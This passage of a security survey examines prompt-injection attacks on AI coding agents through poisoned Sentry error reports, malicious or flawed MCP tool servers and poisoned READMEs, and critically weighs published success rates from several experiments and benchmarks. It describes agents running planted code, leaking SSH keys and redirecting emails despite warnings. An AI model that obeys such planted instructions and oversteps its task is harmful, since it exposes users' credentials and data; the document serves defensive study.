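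Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 real organisations ran Tenet's test code, including at a technology company worth about $250 billion, and that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, the test code checked for credentials and certain configuration files and sent Tenet a summary. Tenet says it marked this traffic as security research and collected no secrets, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*.

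Agentjacking falls somewhere between a demonstration and an incident, because researchers ran it to expose a flaw but their code ran on other people's working machines. That makes it better evidence than a laboratory test, since the attack succeeded against developers with their usual settings, approval prompts and habits. It is also ethically more awkward, because even a package that only measures the size of a configuration file is a stranger's program running on somebody's computer.

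### What the 85% measures

The most quoted figure from this research is a success rate of 85%. The Hacker News (2026) reports it for controlled tests against more than 100 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes it as the rate across the most popular agents, which could be a quite different measure.

That figure is almost certainly not the share of exposed organisations that an attacker could take over, because Tenet counted an organisation as exposed if it had a valid public key that accepted reports, whether or not any developer there had connected an agent to Sentry. The hundred organisations with confirmed execution are about 4% of the 2,388 exposed. That isn't a success rate unless Tenet sent a false report to every exposed organisation, but it shows the gap between exposure and confirmed execution. Many of the exposed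 organisations were probably small, since HEAL Security notes that 71 of them (3%) appeared in Tranco's list of the million most popular websites.

The 85% figure most plausibly means that agents ran the code in about 85% of the cases in which they read a false report. If so, the agents were highly vulnerable to false reports. The figure is little help in estimating how many companies are at risk, because that depends on how many let agents read Sentry's reports. It is also hard to compare with attack success rates from controlled experiments without the number of trials for each agent.

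Some coverage overstated the evidence. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that a single injection compromised all of the $250 billion company's coding agents, and that agents always followed the planted advice, even after a warning. "Always" is hard to reconcile with an 85% success rate, and the other accounts say only that agents at the company ran the code. The article does say it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

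The dates are also slightly odd. Hackread reports that Tenet's validation period ended on 17 June, but Tenet had already published the same count of exposed organisations on 9 June. Tenet may have kept testing and updated its report later.

### Why a warning did not help

Tenet also told agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but the agents still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers, told TechSpective (2026) that once an agent finds what looks like a real problem, it reasons its way to the repair and regards the repair as the result of its own investigation. He said the agent therefore never applies the warning about outside data.

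That is one researcher's interpretation, but a simpler one fits the facts equally well. The developer had asked the agent to fix the errors, and the report contained what looked like the recommended fix. The warning conflicted with that request, and in most cases the agent followed the request.

### Sentry's answer

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which, according to Tenet, it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text from Tenet's test. It also suggested that model makers address the problem with software placed between the model and its tools.

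The Next Web's *Agentjacking* objects that the filter treats the symptom. That is plainly true, since a filter for one string stops only people who copy Tenet's test. But Sentry has a reasonable case on the main point. It has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, and a genuine error message can contain almost anything, including code. A filter strict enough to remove every possible instruction would also remove evidence developers need to find the fault.

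Sentry's case is weaker on how it presents text submitted by outsiders. Tenet stressed that agents could not tell the false advice from Sentry's own guidance by its appearance or structure. Although Sentry can't control what strangers submit, its tool server could mark the fields that outsiders can write to and keep Sentry's own guidance separate from them. Models might still ignore the marks, but a harness could use them, for instance by requiring approval for any command an agent issues after reading a marked field.

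VPNCentral notes that Sentry describes its server as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop, which would put part of the responsibility on developers who let agents run commands unsupervised. Sternberg does not dispute that Sentry cannot simply patch the flaw, but he does not think this excuses anyone. In TechSpective's interview, he compares this to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to agree on who had to secure what. Sentry cannot see what an agent does with a report once it leaves Sentry's servers, and Anthropic cannot know enough about each customer's business to tell a normal package installation from a malicious one.

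Tenet concludes that such an attack can now be stopped only at runtime, when the agent is about to act. Tenet's business is runtime protection, and it has released a free tool to harden Claude Code and Cursor. But David C of the NCSC, who has no product to sell, had already given similar advice.

Tenet also claims that half of the Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to a related technique that also uses fake reports, according to Coker (2026) in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. TechSpective names Cloudflare and Datadog as other companies whose products accept reports through public keys. The Fortune 500 claim calls for the same caution as the figure of 2,388 organisations, because a company can be open to false reports without having an agent that would act on them.

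### From error reports to documentation

The Next Web argues that the same risk applies to support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation. For documentation, this depends on the service. A false error report reaches Sentry without any review, while Microsoft's documentation and even submissions to Context7 get some review.

Documentation could be a more dangerous channel than error reports for two reasons. A poisoned page can reach every agent that looks up the library, while a false error report reaches the developers of one project. Agents also have better reason to obey commands in documentation, because setup guides normally contain them, whereas a command in an error report should look slightly out of place.

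PromptArmor's use of an integration guide to attack Google's Antigravity is the published demonstration closest to this situation. The attack was designed to steal data, and somebody may eventually notice the theft. A guide that only led an agent to choose a weaker security setting would leave much less evidence.

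## Malicious and compromised tool servers

Context7 and Sentry relayed harmful text that outsiders had written, but a tool server can also be harmful itself. A local server runs on the developer's machine, usually with the developer's permissions, so whoever controls it may not need to fool a model to do harm.

An author writes such a server and publishes it as a package, a registry lists it, the developer or the harness installs and starts it, and the author later updates it. Remote servers such as Microsoft's skip most of these steps. Failures are known at every stage. Nearly all are flaws that researchers found before any known attack. The main exception is a package that secretly copied its users' emails.

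### What the author writes for the model

A developer who connects a server relies on its author to describe the tools honestly, because the model reads the descriptions in full and the developer usually doesn't. In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer showed how a server's author could abuse this trust and introduced the term "tool poisoning".

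One demonstration connected the coding agent Cursor to a server whose only visible purpose was to add two numbers, but whose tool description contained planted instructions. When the user asked for a sum, the agent also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and a configuration file that often holds credentials for other tool servers. It passed both to the malicious server as part of the call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version, so the user thought they were approving an addition. Even the expanded view hid the stolen key.

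A second test connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent emails and a malicious one that again offered to add numbers. The malicious tool's description included false information about how to use the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. It never had to call the malicious tool, because that tool's description was already in its context.

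MCP's rule that servers should not see into one another does not protect against this attack, because the malicious server did not need to see into the others. An obscure documentation server can be unsafe to try even if it handles only public text, because its author can influence how the agent uses an email or database server in the same session. Willison wrote more generally in his commentary that month that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

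The word "anything" is too strong, and so is Invariant Labs' claim that models follow such instructions "precisely". The company sells protection for agents, tested one client, and gave no success rate. The 2025 tests did show that the approval dialog could hide the important part of a call. Researchers have since measured how often models obey poisoned descriptions.

An honest author can also write an unsafe server. In August 2026 Amazon disclosed a flaw in its own tool server for Amazon MQ, a service that passes messages between programs. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), the server did not properly restrict which addresses it connected to, so a prompt injection could make it send login credentials to an attacker's address. Amazon fixed this in version 2.0.24. Amazon's name on a server is good evidence of who wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it is safe to use alongside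 untrusted text. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% of some 19,000 server repositories contain exploitable flaws.

### The package that copied emails

Developers who install a package rely heavily on its name. Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' applications, offers a tool server called postmark-mcp on GitHub. In September 2025 somebody using the name "phanpak" published a package with the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The publisher had copied Postmark's code and added one line, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. From version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, the server sent the publisher a blind copy of every email sent through it.

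The Hacker News (2025) reported this as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Paubox points out that the stolen messages could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. Password resets are especially serious because they may let the thief into other accounts.

In this attack, the model called the email tool with the right recipient and text, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would therefore have sent the same emails, and an approval dialog that showed the complete call would not have shown the extra recipient.

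Koi Security noticed the package when its software flagged suspicious behaviour. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports that the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. Removing a package from npm does not remove it from machines that already have it, so anyone who missed the news could have kept leaking email for much longer.

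Nobody knows how many people used the postmark-mcp package. Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643, but that includes the harmless versions and probably many automated downloads. SC Media reports 1,500 downloads a week, which is close to the total because the package was new. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates its upload to 15 September, two days before it turned malicious.

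Koi Security estimated from the weekly downloads that the package may have exposed between 3,000 and 15,000 emails. That range works out to two to ten emails per weekly download, which is a guess about usage rather than a count of stolen messages. Expert Insights cautions that the true number may have been smaller. Koi was less careful in its own report, which refers to "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails".

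In Koi's timeline, the developer first built a legitimate tool, and users came to trust it over versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15. If ThaiCERT's upload date is right, those versions spanned two days, which is hardly long enough to earn a reputation. The package more likely attracted users because it had the name of a real product. A team that waited two weeks before installing any new package would have avoided this one, and so would a developer who followed the link from Postmark's own website.

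Checking the publisher doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account. According to Expert Insights, one phishing email earlier that month let an attacker compromise more than 18 npm packages. These were ordinary packages, not tool servers, but tool servers on npm are published through the same kind of account.

### A connector that let servers run commands

The package mcp-remote connects AI applications to remote tool servers. On 9 July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a serious flaw that let a malicious remote server run commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it through the package. SecurityBrief Asia's *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems* (2025) lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected and 0.1.16 as the fix.

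A remote documentation server can normally affect a developer's machine only by getting an agent to act on its content. This flaw let a server bypass the agent, so developers who used the old package to connect to an untrustworthy server could have lost control of their machines before the agent read a page.

When JFrog published this vulnerability, there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. The official CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), includes an assessment from that day that lists exploitation as "none". That assessment doesn't cover later attacks, and criminals often start using a flaw after its disclosure.

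Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, by contrast, presents the flaw as part of a series about successful attacks on actual organisations and counts 437,000 environments as compromised. That number is probably the package's download count, and downloading a flawed package does not mean that an environment was compromised. Docker also uses the story to promote its own way of running tool servers. SecurityBrief Asia's phrase "real-world scenario" may have added to the confusion, because it describes a realistic set-up in which the attack would work, not an attack that happened.

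### What a registry listing is worth

Registries help developers find tool servers, but a listing does not necessarily mean that anyone has reviewed the server. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, reports that nine of 11 registries accepted a proof-of-concept malicious server submitted by the company's researchers. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that these nine did no review and that only GitHub's registry blocked the entry, which leaves one registry unaccounted for.

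The result is good evidence that a listing alone is little assurance of a server's safety, but it doesn't show that an attacker would have gained any victims. A new entry with no users competes with thousands of others, much like a newly registered library on Context7, and a registry might still remove a harmful server after the first complaint. The postmark-mcp publisher got attention by borrowing a name that people were already looking for.

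OX Security advises developers to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. This is sensible, but one blocked submission is weak evidence that everything in a registry can be trusted.

### Starting a server means running a command

A harness starts a local server by running a command from a configuration entry. It then exchanges messages with the server through the server's standard input and output, a method known as STDIO. The developer relies on nobody else being able to write the configuration entry.

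OX Security's main finding was that the official MCP development kits, which programmers use to build clients and servers, run whatever command the entry contains without first checking that it will start a tool server. If it does something else, the developer sees an error only after the command has run. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about the full findings, counts ten languages whose kits behave this way.

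This changes very little for developers who write their own configuration, because they can already run any command they like. The danger arises when an application lets other people fill in the entry. OX Security found several web applications that did so, some without requiring a login. One was LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, which had 915 copies reachable from the internet. The researchers also ran commands on six live platforms.

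The flaw in DocsGPT, a tool for answering questions about documentation, was easier for its developers to overlook. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, the DocsGPT interface offered only remote servers, but the program behind it still accepted local ones. The developers have repaired their hosted service.

The most relevant case for documentation is a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf. If Windsurf processed web content that an attacker controlled, planted instructions could make it change its own configuration and register a malicious server, which then started without a click from the user. The entry stayed in the configuration, so a page that the agent had opened as reference material could put a lasting program on the developer's machine. When OX Security published its findings, it listed the flaw as reported but not patched.

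In October 2026 Forever Security described a related case, in which a planted instruction file registered a server.

OX Security found the same basic weakness in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these tools asked for at least one approval before changing the configuration, so their makers did not count it as a vulnerability. OX Security objects that users may approve the change without knowing what it contains. Requiring approval does make an attack harder, but as Invariant Labs' experiment with Cursor illustrates, users can only judge what the dialog shows them.

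### Anthropic's reply

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and repeatedly recommended changes to the protocol, but Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and said the design "does represent a secure default". It considers developers responsible for checking what goes into the configuration and did not object to publication. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports one concession, a sentence in Anthropic's security documentation recommending caution with STDIO adapters.

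The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two widely used frameworks, gave similar answers. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a competing gateway for agents, treats the agreement as groupthink, but they could equally have agreed because the answer is reasonable. The configuration entry exists to run a program, as a desktop shortcut does. An application that lets strangers write such entries has a flaw that its own developers are best placed to fix, and several of them did.

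Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, makes that defence harder to accept. Its developers followed Anthropic's recommendation and allowed only a few approved programs to start servers. OX Security bypassed the restriction in one step because one of the approved programs could run other commands. If developers who follow the advice are still exposed, leaving security to each developer will produce many more such failures.

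But the same result counts against one of OX Security's proposals, which was for the official kits to block risky programs by default with a list of allowed commands. Many tool servers are packages that a general-purpose package runner downloads and starts, so a useful list would have to include such runners, and these were the weak point in Flowise. Two other proposals look stronger. One would let a server start only from a fixed manifest, not from an arbitrary command. The other would require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before they could build the command from changing input. Neither would stop a malicious package with a valid manifest, such as postmark-mcp.

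### Where the figure of 200,000 comes from

The "up to 200K servers" in OX Security's headline is partly an estimate. The researchers found 7,374 servers with Shodan, a search engine for devices and programs reachable from the internet. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, an account from May 2026, describes the larger number as an extrapolation from the servers on public addresses.

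The extrapolation therefore multiplied the number of observed instances by about 27. OX Security does not explain that multiplier in its summary. It could be too low, since most local servers run on laptops and company networks that Shodan cannot scan. But those instances are also the hardest for outsiders to reach. A developer's laptop may run the same code as an exposed web application, but if only the developer can edit its configuration, the design does not give an attacker access.

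Penligent, a security vendor, draws the same distinction between vulnerable instances and servers that an attacker could exploit over the internet today. OX Security's own material does not maintain that distinction. The original summary gives "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", while OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* gives "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a minimum and describes instances that might be vulnerable as exposed.

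The figure of 150 million downloads needs similar care. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the official kit, so installing either one can count as two downloads. These two packages, which are not Anthropic's code, account for about half of the total.

The researchers did demonstrate the flaw on live platforms, and 7,374 reachable servers are a serious problem for the people who run them. In an undated post, Patch Day Alert found no confirmed attacks using these flaws and no entries for them in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited.

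### Opening a repository in Amazon Q

In June 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed that Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, could start tool servers that the developer had never chosen. A project can include a configuration file listing its tool servers, so that a team doesn't have to set up each machine by hand, and Amazon Q started the servers listed there. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* explains that anyone who could get a developer to open a malicious repository could therefore run commands on the developer's machine and steal cloud credentials.

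Wiz writes that opening the repository was enough. The Hacker News (2026), which rates the flaw (CVE-2026-12957) 8.5 out of 10 for severity, says the developer also had to trust the workspace. That would give a careful developer a chance to refuse, but it might not help much because the question is about the whole project. Someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it has good reason to say yes, and few people would think they were also allowing unknown programs to start.

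Amazon Q gave a project's author more power than OpenAI's Spec gives the writer of an instruction file. The servers started before the developer asked the assistant to do anything, so neither the model's judgement nor the wording of a request could have made a difference.

Wiz lists 1.65.0 as the fixed version of the language server, which Amazon's editor plug-ins share. AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, gives 1.69.0, probably because it also covers a second flaw. Users need the later version because Amazon offers no workaround. The bulletin applies to the plug-ins for VS Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio.

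### Changes after approval

A developer who has checked and approved a server still relies on its author not to make harmful changes later. Invariant Labs called such a change a "rug pull". Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation, but the server can later supply different descriptions. If an attacker combined this with the email trick in the second Cursor experiment, the attack could be very hard to notice, because the session log would show only calls to trusted tools.

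Invariant Labs recommends **pinning**, in which the client records the approved version of a server and its tools and refuses anything else. It can do this with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. Pinning would have protected developers who had already installed postmark-mcp 1.0.15, but not those who first installed the package on or after 17 September, because they would have pinned the malicious version. A hash of the tool descriptions alone would not have revealed the attack, because the publisher only had to change the code that sent the emails.

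Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. A developer who had pinned mcp-remote at version 0.1.15 would have remained vulnerable until they changed the pin to the fixed version. Teams that pin their servers therefore need a way to learn of security updates and someone responsible for installing them.

Remote documentation servers are harder to pin. The client can compare hashes of their tool descriptions, but it cannot see the code that runs on the operator's machines, and the documentation is supposed to change. The descriptions also change for good reasons. Microsoft, for example, regularly revises those of its Learn server. A client that asked for a new approval after every revision would mostly interrupt people over harmless edits, and many would probably stop reading the requests. A more useful client would show exactly which words had changed and ask for approval only when the new text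 mentions other tools, files or credentials. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a clever attacker could word a change to avoid the filter.

| Date | Component | Link that failed | Was anyone harmed? | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Cursor with test servers | Author's tool descriptions | No, a demonstration | Advice to show full descriptions and pin versions |
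| July 2025 | mcp-remote | Package, through an honest mistake | None known at disclosure | Version 0.1.16 |
| September 2025 | postmark-mcp | Package name and later update | Probably, but the number of users is unknown | Package deleted from npm; users had to remove installed copies |
| April 2026 | Nine of 11 registries | Registry review | No, a test entry | Proposal to verify publishers |
| April 2026 | Launch of local servers in the official kits | Installation | No confirmed attacks; researchers ran commands on six live platforms | Protocol unchanged; some applications patched |
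| June 2026 | Amazon Q Developer | Installation | None known | Language server 1.69.0 |
| August 2026 | Amazon MQ tool server | Author, through an honest mistake | None known | Version 2.0.24 |

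## Experiments with harmful instructions in documentation and tool text

ContextCrush and DockerDash showed that text can make an agent act against its user, but one successful demonstration gives little idea of how often such an attack would work. To estimate that, researchers plant instructions in many files or tool descriptions, run agents on them hundreds or thousands of times, and count the results. Their headline rates range from under 1% to 85%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, and much of it comes from what the researchers chose to count.

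### Planted instructions in 500 README files

In March 2026, Kao and colleagues published the experiment closest to poisoned documentation. It used 500 README files, which introduce a software project and usually explain how to install it. The files came from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, split evenly across five programming languages. In each file's setup or requirements section, one person planted an instruction to send out a private file, and two others checked whether it looked plausible there.

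The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had a terminal, access to files and an internet connection. Its legitimate job was to carry out the installation steps. An attack counted as successful only if the right file arrived at an outside server the researchers controlled. The attack succeeded in up to 85% of runs.

That is the rate for the most effective versions of the attack. A direct order worked best. When the researchers rephrased it as a suggestion, the agent refused more often and, according to its logs, tended to skip steps that looked optional. The programming language and the position of the instruction in the file made little difference.

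How often the agent complied depended heavily on the requested action. It usually complied when the README told it to copy the file to a server or upload it through a web application, but in a breakdown by task, it emailed the file in only one or two of every seven runs. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to see email as risky without learning the same caution about file transfers.

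The attack also worked when the README linked to a page with the instruction. It succeeded slightly more often when the instruction was one or two links away than when it was in the README itself, and less often when it was further away. The researchers conclude that limiting agents to one level of links would help substantially. Their results don't support this well, because an instruction in the README itself or one link away was already among the most effective. Each figure in the breakdown by task also comes from only seven runs. The upload attack, for example, succeeded in six of seven runs without a link and in all seven with one link.

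### Other models and other agents

Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from February 2025, so the 85% is a poor guide to the agents people use at the end of 2026. Kao and colleagues also ran a simulation with Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model ready-made functions, some of which would have leaked private data in a real system. The models called at least one of the unsafe functions in 46% to 79% of runs. No data could leave a machine in this set-up, so the rates measure how often the models made unsafe calls, not how often data was stolen. The paper counts the models as four families, although two come from OpenAI.

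The researchers also tested four complete agents. All of them tried to carry out the planted instructions, but only Claude's computer-use agent succeeded. OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, found the right file and issued a correct transfer command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The paper calls this "a capability gap, not a security gap", which understates the result. Willison recommends restricting outgoing connections for this reason, and here the restriction prevented the theft even though the README had fooled the model.

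### What reviewers and detectors missed

Fifteen people each reviewed three of the altered READMEs, and none identified a planted instruction. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader mentioned nothing odd, and in 18 the reader complained only about grammar or phrasing. In the other three, the reader vaguely felt that something was inappropriate but did not point to the instruction.

Kao and colleagues asked reviewers to identify sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. They deliberately didn't mention security, because they wanted to measure what people notice in ordinary reading. This seems a fair test of a maintainer who skims a contributor's changes to a README, but a maintainer who knew that strangers plant instructions might do much better. The reviewers were also mostly graduate students at one European university, not professional developers.

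The researchers then tested 12 scanners from the security toolkit LLM Guard and six language models as detectors. Eight scanners caught nothing, which is unsurprising because several of them look for things like toxic language or competitors' names. The table gives the share of files that each of the other detectors flagged as unsafe.

| Detector | Harmless READMEs | Instruction in the README | Instruction in a linked file |
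| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymize scanner | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode scanner | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings scanner | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners reacted to commands, addresses and file paths, which harmless setup guides also contain. The PromptInjection scanner flagged the same share of files in every column, so its results were uninformative.

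Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector was reliable without too many false alarms, but some of the models did better than that suggests. With only a short prompt asking whether the file was safe, GPT-4o and o3 flagged 90% of the READMEs with a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones. They did badly when the instruction was in a linked file, perhaps because they saw only the README. If so, a harness could catch more by checking every page as the agent fetches it. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 10%, so the samples may have been small. Even with a 90% detection rate, an attacker who can keep rewording a page would eventually find a version that gets through.

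### The Trusted Executor Dilemma

Kao and colleagues explain these results with what they call the Trusted Executor Dilemma. An agent built to be obedient and helpful carries out harmful steps as it would legitimate ones, because it cannot tell them apart. Teaching it to distrust documentation would make it less useful. Kao and colleagues therefore see the problem as a consequence of how people design agents rather than a fixable bug.

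The argument is strong for a step such as installing a named package, where a harmful instruction can look exactly like a good one, but weaker for the theft in this experiment. Few projects need a private file from the user's machine to install, so an agent could ask before sending one anywhere without losing much usefulness. Sonnet 3.7 already showed some of this caution with email. The paper also recommends closer scrutiny of steps that send files out, and says agents should show such steps to the user first. If that would work, the dilemma applies to fewer cases than its name implies.

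### Poisoned tool descriptions in 12 frameworks

Some newer models are much harder to fool, at least with known attacks. In July 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli connected agents to two tool servers, a legitimate one with five working tools for files and web requests, and a malicious one. A shared folder held a fake secret. The user's request was always harmless, while the malicious server used 45 different methods to try to make the agent read or send data. They tested each method with 18 models in 12 frameworks, counting direct use of OpenAI's API as one of the 12, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a verdict.

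The attack success rate depended most on the model. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. Anthropic's models became less vulnerable from one generation to the next, but Mistral Large 3, at 43.7%, was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor.

Nine frameworks had similar overall rates, between 23.4% and 26.1%, as expected, since none of them validates the text. Two others had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects a tool if another server already uses its name, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios before the model saw anything. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted. Framework developers could adopt either behaviour on purpose.

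Claude Sonnet 5 followed the harmful instructions only ten times, but in four of those cases it first described the text as a prompt injection. Such a warning in the log therefore does not show that the agent stopped.

The set-up may partly explain why so few of the successful attacks ended in a confirmed leak. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker's server could have kept whatever the agent put in that call.

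Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions when a server connects. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine contained instructions to use a neighbouring tool, much as Context7's description does. The low rates for the best models also call for some caution, because the scenarios build on published techniques and the models may have been trained on similar text.

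### Two benchmarks of MCP attacks

Two earlier benchmarks produced higher averages, mostly with older models. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built around 353 tools from 45 real servers. In each case, the description of a poisoned tool was written to make the model misuse a different, legitimate tool. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model issued the harmful call, but did not test whether the call would have worked.

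The models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases, and most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the harmful instructions. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, kept the action the user had chosen but changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. Wrong documentation can have a similar effect when it gives the right installation step with the wrong package name.

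In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real tools and checked whether the agent had changed the workspace as the attacker wanted. Their 2,000 cases covered 12 types of attack on ten models, and the average success rate was 40.35%. That average combines very different results. GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool output that posed as a message from the user (0.33%), but it nearly always complied when a tool requested information that the tool did not need (98.75%). In the paper's example, the tool requests the name of the model behind the agent. Few developers would mind revealing that, but it counts as much toward the average as an attack that alters their data.

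One type of attack in this benchmark closely resembles poisoned documentation, because a legitimate tool returns text that someone else has poisoned. It succeeded in 20% of cases on average. The success rate was 0% against five models and 75% against DeepSeek-V3.1.

Both groups conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, since an attack through tools needs a model that can follow instructions and use tools well. This probably explains some of the zeros, including those for two small Llama and Qwen models that may have failed to carry out the attack. The pattern no longer holds as a general rule, given the results for Anthropic's newest models. The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8b raised its rate in MCPTox from 14.0% to 41.8%, but in a later test Kimi K2 was slightly safer with reasoning than without it.

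### A contest with live attackers

Human attackers can adapt when a model resists, unlike a fixed set of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In coding scenarios it was 2.51%, lower than for other uses of tools.

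The contestants had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. They saw the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could revise their text after watching the agent respond. The organisers also had the providers' additional filters turned off. However, most scenarios were made harder by requiring the agent's final reply to conceal what had happened. The success rates are low largely because every unsuccessful draft counts as an attempt.

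The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. These worked on Opus 4.5 in 2.5% of cases and on Qwen3 VL 235B in 53%. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that transfer between models are a risk for shared documentation, because many different agents read the same page.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest, with rounds as recent as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan relaunched the contest in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a bounty for attacks on production harnesses, which should give a better idea of the risk to users because the earlier contest tested models in prepared conversations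 rather than in finished products.

Willison (2026) discussed a small public challenge in June in which all 6,000 attempts failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But failed attempts by amateurs are weak evidence of how a skilled attacker would do, and Willison still advised against deploying systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

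### Why the rates differ

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 depend heavily on how they are counted. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in hazardous settings, such as a desktop with a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up.

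| Test | What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public contest | All attempts, including discarded drafts | 0.5% |
| Contest attacks, rerun | Attacks that had already worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Strong attacks | Success on a single try | 4.7% |
| Strong attacks | Success within ten tries | 33.6% |
| Public contest | Scenarios in which anyone ever succeeded | 35.1% |
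| Hazardous settings | Tasks in which at least one of three runs caused harm | 54.7% |
| Strong attacks | Success within 100 tries | 63% |

If each strong attack had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed within ten tries 38% of the time, because 1 − 0.953<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.38, and almost certainly within 100. The measured 63% is well below that, so some attacks probably failed consistently while others succeeded. The single-try rate is a reasonable estimate of the risk to one reader of a poisoned documentation page. But someone who poisons a popular page needs only a few victims among thousands of readers, and can edit the page if the attack fails.

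Headline figures also tend to be the highest results. The 85% comes from the best version of one attack, and MCPTox's 72.8% comes from the most vulnerable model it tested. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which attacks through rule files, templates and tool servers hijacked coding editors in up to 84% of cases. Averages over all the attacks and models would be lower, though they depend on which ones the researchers included.

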